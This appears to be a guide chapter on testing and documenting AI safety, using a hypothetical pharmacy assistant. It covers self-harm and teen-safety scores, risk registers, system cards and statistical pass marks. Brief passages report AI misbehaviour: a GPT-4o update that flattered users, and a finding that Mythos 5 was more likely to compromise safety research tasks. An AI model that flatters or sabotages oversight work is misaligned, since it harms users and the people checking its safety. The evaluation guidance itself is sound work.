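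OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates how often such conversations occur.

| Sign in the conversation | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
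| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The groups overlap, and OpenAI warns that the estimates could change substantially as its methods improve. Even so, 0.15% is 1,500 people in every million. If signs of suicidal thinking or intent were as common in the pharmacy's questions as in ChatGPT messages, they would appear in about 50 of its 100,000 monthly questions. The true number could be higher, because people who are thinking about an overdose have a reason to ask a pharmacy about tablets.

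OpenAI already tested for suicide and self-harm before each release. In October 2025 it decided to add emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies to its baseline safety testing for future models, and the card for its next model, GPT-5.1, lists both in the pre-deployment review. OpenAI also ran the new tests on the August 2025 version of its default model, which it had released before the tests existed. That version scored 0.273 on mental health and 0.507 on emotional reliance, where 1 would mean no disallowed replies. The October version scored 0.926 and 0.976. Because OpenAI built the tests from cases that its models handled badly, the scores do not measure performance in ordinary use, but the August results show that a model can pass a release review with a serious weakness that nobody has written a test for.

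### Long conversations

OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* lists long conversations as an area where the company's safeguards need strengthening. A test that supplies a fixed transcript and grades only the next reply will miss much of this problem, because a real user reacts to each answer and may keep pressing the model for an hour.

OpenAI now also uses simulated users who respond to what the model writes. It grades every reply in the conversation, so an unsafe reply halfway through counts even if the conversation ends well. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the system card for an August update to ChatGPT, gives the results for both the new main model, GPT-5.6 Sol, and the model it replaced.

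| Simulated conversations | GPT-5.5 Instant (June 2026) | GPT-5.6 Sol (August 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.991 | 0.981 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.989 | 0.961 |
| Self-harm | 0.967 | 0.901 |

The self-harm score fell from 0.967 to 0.901, a statistically significant drop. The share of replies that broke the policy therefore tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. At that rate, a conversation with 20 replies would contain about two unsafe ones on average.

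OpenAI released the model anyway. It had seen no increase in undesirable responses in a trial with real users, and it promised to keep monitoring and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. The live trial is relevant evidence, because the simulated users are deliberately difficult. But dangerous conversations are rare and hard to detect, so a live trial can easily miss a change in how the model handles the worst of them. The card compares the self-harm score with earlier models' scores rather than with a pass mark, so readers cannot tell how low the score would have had to fall to stop the release.

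In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that the new model did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in all three kinds of simulated conversation. It also did better in tests where a user's intention to harm themselves or others is clear from the whole conversation but not from any single message. OpenAI's October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), lists a further test called MentalHealthBench. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), from November, is the best starting point for judging the current product.

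### Users under 18

Some answers that are acceptable for an adult are unsuitable for a 14-year-old. OpenAI sets stricter limits for teenagers on sexual content, emotional reliance, eating disorders and age-restricted goods, and trains its models not to engage in romantic role-play with them. It published separate test results for under-18s for the first time in August 2026. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.987 on self-harm but 0.808 on eating disorders, which means it failed almost one in five of the eating-disorder cases, which were deliberately hard. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-6 Astra had improved on GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories, with some of the largest gains on eating disorders.

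Outside testers judged ChatGPT much more harshly. The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, published in October 2026, rated it an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18. The institute, part of the US advocacy group Common Sense Media, tried more than 4,000 prompts before and after OpenAI launched a special mode for teenagers. Some protections worked, including the refusal of explicit sexual role-play. But when testers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent, no parent received an alert. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, describes a tester who posed as a 13-year-old and spent 15 minutes talking about hurting herself. Other conversations lasted 30 minutes or an hour, also without an alert.

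These findings are compatible with OpenAI's self-harm score of 0.987, because that score measures the model's replies, while the institute was testing a notification feature that depends on other parts of the system. Parents rely on both, so an organisation that promises an alert needs a requirement for it (for example, that a parent receives it within ten minutes of an explicit statement of suicidal intent) and a test on both newly created and older accounts.

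Deployers don't have to write all their rules for teenagers from scratch. OpenAI's *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (2026) introduces written policies that developers can use with an open-weight safety model to classify content. The pharmacy would still have to add its own rules, such as what to tell a 15-year-old who asks about using laxatives to lose weight.

### Impact assessment and consultation

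The tests described so far depend on somebody having thought of the harm. An impact assessment is a structured way to work out how a system could affect people, for better or worse, before its design is fixed. ISO/IEC 42001 requires organisations to carry one out, and to repeat it at planned intervals or when they propose significant changes. ISO/IEC 42005, a companion standard published in 2025, explains how to do the assessment. It gives guidance, not requirements, so an auditor cannot certify an organisation against it.

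Under ISO/IEC 42005, the organisation decides who is responsible for the impact assessment, when to do it and which uses are sensitive enough to need closer review. It then documents the system and the people it could affect, much as it does when identifying hazards. It sets out the benefits and harms those people could experience and records what it will do about them, who approved the assessment and when to review it.

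Consultation should include people who will never use the system but will be affected by its results. The pharmacy chain might speak to parents, people who take medicine for a mental illness, Polish-speaking customers, counter staff and a local crisis service. It should speak to them before writing requirements, while features are still easy to drop, then again when the requirements are in draft and after a trial. If it only reads out finished plans at a single meeting, people can influence little except the wording.

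Each finding should lead to a requirement, a design change or a written reason for doing nothing. Suppose a Polish-speaking parent mentions that her family measures syrup with a kitchen spoon. The chain could then require the assistant to give liquid doses in millilitres and recommend the measuring device in the box, and testers could check both in every language. If people with a mental illness object to the assistant looking up past purchases at all, changing the wording of its replies would not resolve the objection, and the chain would have to consider removing the feature.

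In 2025, more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care practitioners helped OpenAI by writing ideal replies, devising clinical analyses of the model's responses or rating those responses for safety. OpenAI also had outside experts review its definitions of good and bad behaviour, and it worked with its network of clinicians to produce tests that it now runs on new models before release.

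The clinicians who reviewed more than 1,800 replies found 39% to 52% fewer undesirable ones from the updated model than from the older GPT-4o, but they agreed with one another on whether a reply was desirable only 71% to 77% of the time. A 92% compliance score from an automated marker therefore reflects only one interpretation of a standard that experts dispute. The pharmacy chain should have two clinicians mark each crisis reply, ask a third to settle disagreements, and rewrite any requirement they repeatedly disagree on.

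OpenAI's list of contributors is incomplete because it names only professionals. Someone who has lived through a psychotic episode might object to replies that a psychiatrist approves, such as ones that repeat a hotline number every time the user writes.

### Harmful answers and needless refusals

A system that refuses more often will give fewer dangerous answers, but it will also turn away more people who need help. For example, a parent whose toddler has swallowed paracetamol may lose several minutes to a message about crisis support. A test that counts only harmful answers doesn't measure this harm, and would give a perfect score to a system that refused everything.

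To measure both errors, testers need one set of requests that the system should not answer in full and another set of harmless requests that look similar. The pharmacy could run both sets at each setting of its filter and then estimate what would happen in a month with 50 messages that show suicidal thinking or intent. The figures here are invented.

| Filter setting | Crisis messages missed | Harmless questions refused |
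|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 10 | 200 |
| Cautious | 2 | 3,000 |

Under the cautious setting, the filter catches eight more crisis messages and refuses 2,800 more harmless questions, or 350 for each additional crisis message caught. Most of those refusals might be minor annoyances, but a few could delay an emergency call. The chain needs to consider who sent the 3,000 refused questions as well as how many there are. If most came from Polish speakers whose phrasing the filter misclassifies, the cautious setting also creates a fairness problem.

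A better model can sometimes reduce both unsafe answers and unnecessary refusals. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5 while refusing fewer legitimate ones. Such a change, which economists call a Pareto improvement, is easy to approve because it leaves neither group worse off. Developers can also reduce the harm a false alarm does. OpenAI trains its models to give "safe completions", which offer as much help as is safe, perhaps a partial or high-level answer, instead of refusing outright. The pharmacy's assistant could tell everyone who mentions a possible overdose to call the emergency services, and give the crisis line in the same reply.

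Once the easy improvements have been made, someone has to choose between settings that fail different groups of people. Neither the engineer who adjusts the filter nor a sales manager who sees only the complaints about refusals should make that choice alone. The risk owner should present the options and both error rates to clinicians and affected customers, and recommend one option. The approver should then decide and record the reasons, because they are accountable for the people the chosen setting fails.

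The same conflict arises over whether teenagers should have access at all. The Youth AI Safety Institute wants them kept off ChatGPT until it is safe for them. OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) compares that to telling an earlier generation to avoid the internet until they turned 18, and reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. That figure suggests how many would lose something under a ban, but it cannot settle the question because it does not count those whom ChatGPT harms. OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the answer.

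Protecting teenagers can also conflict with privacy, since the system has to know or guess who is under 18. A wrong guess either exposes a child to adult content or restricts an adult. Tech Policy Press' *Teen safety is the price of admission for OpenAI and its peers* questions whether more safety has to mean less privacy. The pharmacy can often avoid this trade-off, for example by having the assistant give everyone the safer answer about laxatives without asking for a date of birth.

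### Mittelstadt's objection

In *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019), Brent Mittelstadt, a data ethics researcher at Oxford, counted at least 84 initiatives that had issued ethical principles for AI. He noted that many were converging on a set that resembled the principles of medical ethics. He argued that medicine can work with such principles because it has four supports that AI development lacks: common aims and a duty to put the patient first, a long professional history with shared norms, proven methods for turning principles into practice, and strong legal and professional accountability. He also warned that agreement on words like "fairness" can hide deep disagreement about what they require.

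A traceable chain from principle to pass mark supplies part of what is missing, namely much of the third item. For example, OpenAI's published rules for its models include supporting users' real-world relationships. The company turned that into a description of unhealthy reliance and then into a test that it runs before release. The chain also reveals disagreements. Two people who both favour fairness may find that only one of them would accept a five-point gap between languages.

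The reply is much weaker on the other three. A pharmacist has a professional duty to the customer, while a product team answers to an employer that wants to launch. That employer usually writes the requirement, chooses the test and sets the pass mark, so it can trace every test to a requirement and still set the standard too low. It can also release a model after a bad result, as OpenAI did in August 2026. OpenAI published that result and its reasons, so outsiders could criticise the decision, but traceability gave them no power to change it.

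Mittelstadt's objection therefore still holds in part. A good chain from principle to test makes principles specific enough to act on, but it cannot make an organisation choose a demanding standard or stick to it. That requires independent checks, an approver who can refuse, and laws that apply when the approver makes the wrong decision.

### Principles that resist measurement

Some principles are hard to turn into a score without losing most of their meaning. Dignity is difficult because people disagree about what counts as respectful, and autonomy because the same firm advice can help one customer decide and pressure another. Accountability is a property of the organisation rather than of the system's answers. Effects on friendships or on trust in pharmacists may take years to appear, and most happen outside the chat.

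Partial measures are still useful. For example, a tester can count replies that encourage a lonely user to see friends, although the count won't show whether the user does. But an approver who receives a page of scores may assume that the principles missing from it are satisfied. Scores can also outweigh a tester's doubts, as happened in 2025 when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

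The approver should receive a short written judgement on each of these principles, with the same standing as a test result. It should state who made the judgement, what they examined and what they concluded, and quote the strongest disagreement. The conclusion should be limited to "acceptable", "acceptable with conditions" or "not acceptable", because a page of general reflections is easy to ignore.

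Suppose the pharmacy wants to know whether its assistant treats people who take methadone, a treatment for opioid dependence, with respect. An addiction pharmacist and three people who take it read 40 conversations. They find the facts correct, but two of them object that the assistant keeps warning about misuse when the customer has asked only about opening hours. The group judges the assistant acceptable on condition that the chain removes those warnings, while one member argues that it should not discuss methadone at all. The approver has to respond to both the condition and the dissent in the sign-off. The chain can also turn the condition into a test by counting how often the assistant adds an unprompted warning about misuse.

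## How to record risks and test evidence

The pharmacy chain now has a ranked list of hazards and a requirement for each serious one. Over the coming months, the supplier will update the model, engineers will rewrite the instructions, and some staff will change jobs. The chain uses the risk register to keep track of each risk through these changes. A pharmacist who joins a year from now should be able to open an entry and find out what could go wrong, what the chain has done about it and what nobody knows yet.

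### A register entry before testing

Twelve fields are enough for most risks. This invented entry covers the children's dosing risk as it stands the day before testing begins.

| Field | What belongs there | Children's dosing risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | A specific event | The assistant states too high a dose for a child |
| Who is harmed | Everyone at risk, including non-users | Children whose parents or carers follow the answer |
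| Severity | The rating and its definition | 5 (death or permanent injury) |
| Likelihood | The rating and its source | 3 without the filter (an estimated three dangerous answers a month) |
| Owner | One named person | Ruth Adeyemi, chief pharmacist |
| Safeguards | Each measure, with any evidence that it works | Filter that sends these questions to a pharmacist (caught 95% in trials); instruction to answer from official leaflets (untested) |
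| Linked tests | Every test that bears on the risk | D1: dose questions with the filter off. D2: the same questions, misspelt and rambling, with the filter on. D3: hand-over to a pharmacist, including follow-up questions |
| Result | Scores, failures and dates | None yet |
| System version | The exact configuration under test | 0.4 |
| Residual risk | What remains, as a range if uncertain | Between two and 18 dangerous answers a year |
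| Status | Open, accepted or closed | Open |
| Date for review | A date, and events that bring it forward | 15 January 2027, or sooner if any component changes |

The approver can see from the blank result that nobody has yet tested how the whole system handles a potentially fatal error. The residual risk is a range because nobody knows yet whether the filter misses the same questions that the model gets wrong. D2 should settle that, and the owner can then replace the range with a measured figure.

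The owner is one person because members of a team can each assume that somebody else is dealing with the problem. She also needs enough authority to get the filter changed.

"Closed" should mean that the hazard can no longer occur, for instance because the chain has removed the feature that looks up past purchases. If the dosing risk passes all its tests and the approver accepts what remains, its status becomes "accepted" and it stays on the register with a new review date.

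### Linking risks, tests and failures

Traceability means that anyone can start from a risk and find its evidence, or the reverse. Every risk should link to at least one test, every test result to a version of the whole system, and every failure to a fix or a recorded decision to accept it.

Suppose a tester runs D1 on version 0.4, and the assistant gives the parent of a two-year-old the dose for a ten-year-old. The tester logs the question, the full answer and the version. An engineer finds that the search fetched the wrong leaflet and fixes the search, creating version 0.5. The team repeats D1 on version 0.5 and adds the new result beneath the old one. They keep the old result so that others can see why the search works as it does and check that a later change hasn't brought the fault back. If the engineer can't fix the fault, the approver has to accept it in writing, with reasons, before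 the system can go live.

Once these links exist, it takes minutes to search the register for risks with no test, results with no version and failures with no outcome. The search should also look for tests that link to no risk, since someone may have been worried about a hazard but never entered it.

A score needs enough context for others to judge it. *Audit Cards* (2025), which draws on 25 earlier works about AI evaluation, recommends recording who the evaluators were, what access and resources they had, the scope, the methodology, the integrity of the process and the arrangements for review. For D1, the chain would name the pharmacists who marked the answers and note whether the product team could change their marks. Zhou adds that audit records should contain enough detail about prompts, model versions and outputs to investigate an incident, without exposing protected data.

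### What to version

A test result applies to a particular combination of components, so the chain needs a version number for the combination as well as for each component.

| Component | What to record | A change that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| Model | The supplier's exact version name, and settings such as randomness | The supplier redirects a general name, such as "latest", to a new model |
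| Instructions | The full text | A manager adds "keep answers short", and warnings disappear |
| Data sources | A dated copy of the leaflets, and the search settings | A manufacturer revises a leaflet |
| Tools | Each tool, and what it can read or change | The purchase look-up gains access to older orders |
| Filters | The version and the sensitivity setting | Someone loosens the filter to reduce pharmacists' workload |
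| Interface | The wording and layout around each answer | A redesign hides the button for reaching a pharmacist |

Software should write the combined version number into every test result, because people forget to. The live system should also report its number, so that the chain can check before each gate that it is about to release the version it tested.

Suppose somebody loosens the filter without recording it, and the share of children's dose questions that it catches falls from 95% to 80%. Even if its misses are unrelated to the model's mistakes, dangerous answers rise from about two a year to about seven, while the register still shows the old figure. In March, an engineer notices the new setting but can't find out when it changed, so the chain can't tell which D2 results describe the current filter. The D1 results should still be valid, because testers ran D1 with the filter off. But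 the chain can rely on them only if nothing else has changed, and it can't confirm that from an incomplete change log, so it has to run the tests again. If someone had recorded the change, the chain could have repeated only the tests that involve the filter.

Zhou recommends rerunning a fixed set of important tests whenever the model, the prompt templates, the search ranking or a large part of the document collection changes. A change to the filter or to a tool's permissions should trigger the same tests.

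Large developers also make version errors. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April. The next day it removed a quotation from an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, that the card had credited to Mythos Preview. It also corrected its account of findings by Eleos AI Research to match the latest version of their report. As far as the list of corrections shows, neither mistake affected a safety score, but a test result can be recorded under the wrong model's name in the same way. Anthropic was right to publish a dated list of corrections, because anyone who had already relied on the document could see what had changed.

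### Documents for different readers

The register is a working file that few people outside the team will read. Developers and deployers use their records to write other documents, each for a reader with a particular decision to make.

| Document | Main reader | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Model card | Someone choosing a model or building on it | To judge whether the model suits an intended use |
| System card | Customers, researchers, officials and the public | To learn what the developer tested and found before release |
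| Capabilities Report | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | To decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold |
| Safeguards Report | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group | To decide whether the safeguards reduce the risk of severe harm enough |
| Safety case | The approver and independent reviewers | To test the argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use |

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in 2019 as a short document to accompany a trained model. It describes the model's intended uses and how well it performs, including for different groups of people. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) still uses that proposal as the baseline for comparing newer documents.

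A system card should cover the product that people use, including its safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, published in July 2026, covers three models. It reports that OpenAI treats all three as having reached its "High" capability threshold for cybersecurity and for biological and chemical risk, and none as having reached it for AI self-improvement. *Blueprints of Trust* (2025) finds that most system cards concentrate on the underlying model and leave out components such as login controls, logging and limits on use. The pharmacy's customers depend on those components when a stranger tries to look up their purchases.

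OpenAI's two internal reports feed the recommendations of its Safety Advisory Group, a group of the company's leaders. The Capabilities Report contains the results of automated evaluations for dangerous abilities, plus any observations that affect how to interpret them. If a model has reached a threshold, the group also needs a Safeguards Report, which OpenAI specifies should include:

- the ways in which severe harm could occur in this deployment, each matched to safeguards and security controls
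- details of how well those safeguards work
- an assessment of the residual risk
- any notable limitations of the information.

The final item is worth copying, because a team under pressure to launch has little reason to volunteer the weaknesses in its own evidence.

OpenAI expects most deployments to reuse many existing safeguards, with little new testing. Reuse saves work but makes versioning more important, because a filter that worked on one model's answers may do worse on another's. The company recognises that changes such as letting customers fine-tune a model, releasing its weights or adding significant features can make existing reports inapplicable. OpenAI was still using the framework behind these reports in September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the first model to meet the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity.

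The same records are also the basis for the approver's written sign-off and for the Model Report that the EU's code of practice requires from some developers.

### Checklists and safety cases

A safety case requires the team to explain why the results, taken together, justify releasing the system, whereas a reviewer using a checklist confirms that the team has done each task on it. Zhou points to AMLAS, an established method for building safety cases for machine-learning components. It covers hazard analysis, data management and evidence that the component works under its real operating conditions.

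Suppose the pharmacy chain wants to argue that version 0.5 is safe enough to answer questions about children's medicines on its website. Its estimate of two dangerous answers a year depends on three claims:

- The filter sends 95% of questions about children's doses to a pharmacist.
- The model gives a dangerous figure for one in every 1,000 of these questions.
- The filter is no more likely to miss a question that the model gets wrong than any other.

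A checklist would probably have boxes for testing the filter and testing the model, and the chain would tick both. It might not cover the third claim, which determines whether there are two dangerous answers a year or 18. In a safety case, the chain has to write that claim down because the calculation doesn't work without it, and a reviewer can then ask to see D2.

OpenAI's framework comes close to a safety case in its treatment of malicious users. For every plausible known route to severe harm, the company wants to establish at least one of three claims: users can't get the dangerous help out of the model, monitoring will catch them before they do unacceptable damage, or only people who can be trusted have access. The framework lists possible evidence for each claim. For monitoring, this includes how many accounts red teamers can create without detection and how long staff take to block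 a newly discovered bypass. The argument depends on the list of routes being complete, because a safeguard matched to one route may do nothing about another that nobody thought of.

Checklists are quick, work the same way for every product, and catch omissions that a well-written argument can hide. Safety cases take skilled people's time, and the people who write them usually want to reach a particular conclusion, so someone else has to look for flaws in the argument. The pharmacy could reasonably use a checklist to confirm that every register entry is complete, and write safety cases only for risks with a severity of 5, since a ​full safety case for the branch opening hours would waste a week of a pharmacist's time.

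### How complete published documents are

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reports that whether an open model's card covers safety depends more on the model's developer than on its popularity. The study searched for safety keywords, which is a generous test because a card can mention "bias" without reporting a measurement. Widely used models, including those from DeepSeek and Mistral, were among both the sparsely and the extensively documented, so a deployer can't assume that a popular model is well documented.

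Mamirov and colleagues also assessed depth by grading 100 cards from Hugging Face on 11 topics, marking each topic as detailed, merely mentioned or absent. More than 90% of the cards covered the model's architecture and performance metrics. About 65% covered safety evaluation, often superficially. Information about how to use a model appeared under 97 different section names, which makes comparing two models slow.

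Three language models then scored the public documentation of 50 models by majority vote, with extra weight for safety topics. The largest gap was in the documentation of deceptive behaviour, where the 50 models lost 148 of a possible 200 points (four per model).

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, ranging from training data to a model's effects after release. Seven companies submitted their own reports, and the researchers gathered information on the other six. The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies tended to publish evaluation results but not enough detail for outsiders to reproduce them, and none adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. A model trained on the test questions can score highly without being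 any safer or more capable.

The average was 58 in 2024, but the fall since then exaggerates the change in transparency, because the researchers replaced many indicators and added new companies. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges the new criteria. Some of the decline is still real. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

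xAI came joint last in Wan and colleagues' index but scored about 80% on Mamirov and colleagues' scorecard, probably mainly because the two assess different things. Mamirov and colleagues give 45% of the marks to critical risks and safety evaluation, whereas Wan and colleagues spread theirs across the whole supply chain, including data and computing power. A buyer should therefore check which topics a transparency score covers before relying on it. Neither score measures whether a company's safety claims are true.

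Documentation is weakest for complete systems. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) recorded 45 facts about each of 30 widely used AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with limited human involvement. They used only public information and companies' corrections, and a second researcher reviewed every entry. They found no information for 135 of the 240 safety fields (56%). Only four agents came with safety evaluations of the agent itself. According to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, 13 of the agents operate at "frontier levels" of autonomy, and only four of those 13 disclose any such evaluations. A supplier's card for the underlying model won't provide the missing information, because the tools and permissions that let an agent do damage are part of the complete system.

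*Preventing AI-Generated CSAM Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety* (2026) reports a manual check of the public documents for 14 popular image and video generators. Midjourney, Grok Imagine, Pika and Luma had no public model card. Among the products with one, only OpenAI's Sora models had dedicated sections on child safety and child sexual abuse material. The other companies may have safeguards they haven't described, but a deployer choosing between these products has no published evidence of them.

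Cards tied to public releases also miss what developers do with models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) notes that uses such as ongoing AI research may go unreported, and suggests regular reports that don't depend on a launch. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that an unreleased model's break-in helped prompt OpenAI to rewrite its framework. A card published at launch would have come too late.

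A long, detailed system card can still mislead readers. Researchers at Simula, a Norwegian institute, compared Anthropic's card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 with earlier Anthropic cards and with others from OpenAI and Google. Their paper, *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, reports that outsiders couldn't reproduce several of the strongest benchmark results. Anthropic also put a reassuring headline above a finding by the UK's AI safety institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks. The researchers found comparable problems in OpenAI's documentation. A simple remedy would be to list on the first page every result that got worse.

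### How records fail

A risk entry without a real owner often looks complete. The owner field may contain "Product team" or the name of someone who has left the organisation, and the review date may have passed without any change to the entry. The simplest check is to phone the listed owner and ask for the latest test result.

When a team closes a risk without evidence, its status is "closed" but the result field is blank or refers to an earlier version of the system. A cluster of closures in the week before a gate deserves particular attention. The register can prevent most unsupported closures if it is set up to reject any that lack a result or a description of the change that removed the hazard.

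Documents written after the decision are harder to spot, because they can be accurate and well organised. The dates usually reveal them. If the approver signed on Monday and the file history shows that work on the safety case began on Wednesday, the safety case played no part in the decision. Another sign is that every finding supports the launch. Mamirov and colleagues blame poor documentation partly on engineers, safety staff and communications staff working separately, which leaves information scattered. If the chain writes its reports directly from the register, it has less to reconstruct later.

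The public version may also omit material the approver saw. Some omissions are justified, since publishing a working method for getting round a safeguard would help attackers. OpenAI's policy lets it redact or summarise published results to protect safety or intellectual property. Anthropic refers readers of its September 2026 system card to a separate Risk Report from August, which it published in redacted form. Outsiders who can see that material is missing still can't judge whether it would have changed their minds.

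A developer can reduce the problem by listing every omission and the reason for it, and by stating in the public version what kind of material it removed. Before publication, someone who has read both versions should confirm that both support the same conclusion. If the approver saw that the self-harm score had fallen and the public can read only that the system "performed well overall", the developer has left out a fact that a parent would want to know.

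## How to set pass marks and read test results

The result field in the register entry for children's doses is still empty, and the pharmacy chain has to decide what result would be good enough before anyone fills it in. A pass mark set just below the score from a quick trial can look strict while still allowing dangerous answers. For example, if version 0.4 answers 99.5% of dose questions safely, the chain might set the pass mark at 99%. But the assistant receives 3,000 questions about children's doses a month, so a 1% failure rate would mean 30 dangerous answers a month before the filter removes any.

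### Start from the harm

The chain should instead work backwards, from the number of harmful answers it could tolerate to the failure rate that would produce that number.

1. Severity: a dangerous dose could kill a child, so the chain decides that no more than two such answers a year should reach parents. (The approver has to accept that figure.)
2. Expected use: 3,000 questions a month is 36,000 a year, and two in 36,000 is 1 in 18,000. This is the limit for the whole system.
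3. Safeguards: if the filter catches 95% of the model's mistakes, one in 20 gets through, so the model itself can fail on 1 question in 900. The chain rounds this to a slightly stricter 1 in 1,000.

The third step depends heavily on the filter. If the filter catches only half of the questions the model gets wrong, the model's limit becomes 1 in 9,000.

Milder harms can have much looser limits. If customers ask 5,000 questions a month about opening hours and the chain can accept 100 wasted trips, the limit is 1 wasted trip per 50 questions.

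Besides the limit, the chain has to write down in advance the number of test questions, where they come from, how many failures it will allow, who marks the answers and exactly what counts as a failure. The definition of a failure is the easiest of these to bend later. If the assistant gives a dose 5% above the leaflet's maximum, a team about to launch can easily persuade itself that 5% isn't dangerous. The chain could avoid that argument by counting any dose above the leaflet's maximum for the child's age or weight as a failure. Zhou also recommends decision rules that connect results to actions, such as blocking release or requiring further review, because otherwise even a well-designed test may change nothing.

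### How many questions a test needs

The chain wants to know whether the model gives a dangerous dose less than once in 1,000 questions. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) treats this kind of decision as a statistical test that starts by assuming the system is unsafe. The system passes only if a system at or above the limit would have very little chance, usually 5% or less, of doing as well. This threshold is called 95% confidence.

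If the true failure rate is *p*, the model has a 1 − *p* chance of answering one question safely and a (1 − *p*)ⁿ chance of answering all of *n* independent questions safely. At a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, that second chance falls to 5% when 0.999ⁿ = 0.05, or *n* is about 2,995. For small failure rates, *n* is close to 3 divided by the limit, which is known as the rule of three. The chain therefore needs about 3,000 questions with no failures. For questions about opening hours, where the limit is 1 in 50, it needs only about 150.

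*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026), which applies the same rule to laser-based object detection, notes that this number is a minimum and that any failure raises it. Suppose the model gives two dangerous doses in 3,000. The observed rate is 0.67 in 1,000, which is below the limit, but a model with a true rate of 2.1 in 1,000 would have a 5% chance of giving two or fewer. The upper bound is therefore about 2.1 in 1,000, and the system fails because this is above the limit.

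A test that allows no failures can also fail good systems. The chain can make the test fairer by asking more questions and allowing a few failures, as long as it sets both numbers beforehand.

| Failures allowed | Questions needed | Chance of passing if the true rate is 1 in 1,000 | If it is 1 in 2,000 | If it is 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,750 | 5% | 31% | 92% |
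| 2 | 6,300 | 5% | 39% | 97% |
| 3 | 7,800 | 5% | 45% | 99% |

A model whose rate of dangerous answers is a tenth of the limit would fail a 3,000-question test about a quarter of the time, but would almost always pass a 7,800-question test. The chain's early estimate for its model was one dangerous answer in 1,000, which is exactly the limit, so it should expect the model to fail unless its engineers make the answers considerably safer.

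### From a failure rate to a number of people

A pass mark limits the rate of wrong answers, so the number customers receive also depends on how many questions they ask. If the chain applied the limit of 1 in 1,000 to wrong answers of every kind across all 100,000 monthly questions, it would allow up to 100 wrong answers a month, or 1,200 a year. If use doubles after launch, so does the harm, even though the test result hasn't changed.

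Suppose the chain adds a check that catches 95% of errors. That should leave five of the 100, but only if the check and the model don't tend to fail on the same questions. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give a formula for how often two imperfect judges fail together:

shared failures = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two failure rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between the two kinds of failure, which is zero if they are unrelated. For the pharmacy, the model's failure rate *p*₁ is 0.001 and the check's failure rate *p*₂ is 0.05.

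| Relation between the check's misses and the model's mistakes | Wrong answers that reach customers each month |
|---|---|
| Unrelated (*ρ* = 0) | 5 |
| Slightly related (*ρ* = 0.05) | 39 |
| The check misses every question that the model gets wrong (*ρ* ≈ 0.14) | 100 |

A correlation of 0.05 is tiny by most standards, but it multiplies the number of wrong answers that get past the check by almost eight because the model's mistakes are so rare. The check would miss an error on 5,000 of the 100,000 questions, and those 5,000 could include all 100 of the model's mistakes.

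To measure what share of mistakes the check catches, the chain has to run it on real mistakes, collected from earlier versions of the assistant or from deliberately hard questions. A trial on ordinary questions can't measure this. By the rule of three, if the check catches all of 60 real mistakes, the chain can be 95% confident that the check catches at least 95% of similar mistakes.

### New questions and repeated runs

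The calculations assume 3,000 independent questions. Asking 300 questions ten times each also produces 3,000 answers, but if the model's failures depend on the question, this still counts as a test of 300 questions. If there are no failures, the test shows only that the model fails on fewer than about 1 question in 100.

Failures often depend on the question. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, varied the names and numbers in school maths problems to make roughly 100,000 versions of each. On one problem, 82% of a small model's failures involved the fraction 2/7. On another, 86% of a different model's failures came when a recipe ratio used the number 1 for cups of water, which led the model to convert needlessly into teaspoons. The models repeated these mistakes when given the same question again. The pharmacy's assistant might likewise handle every dose correctly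 except for a syrup sold in two strengths, and no number of repeated runs on other products would reveal the error.

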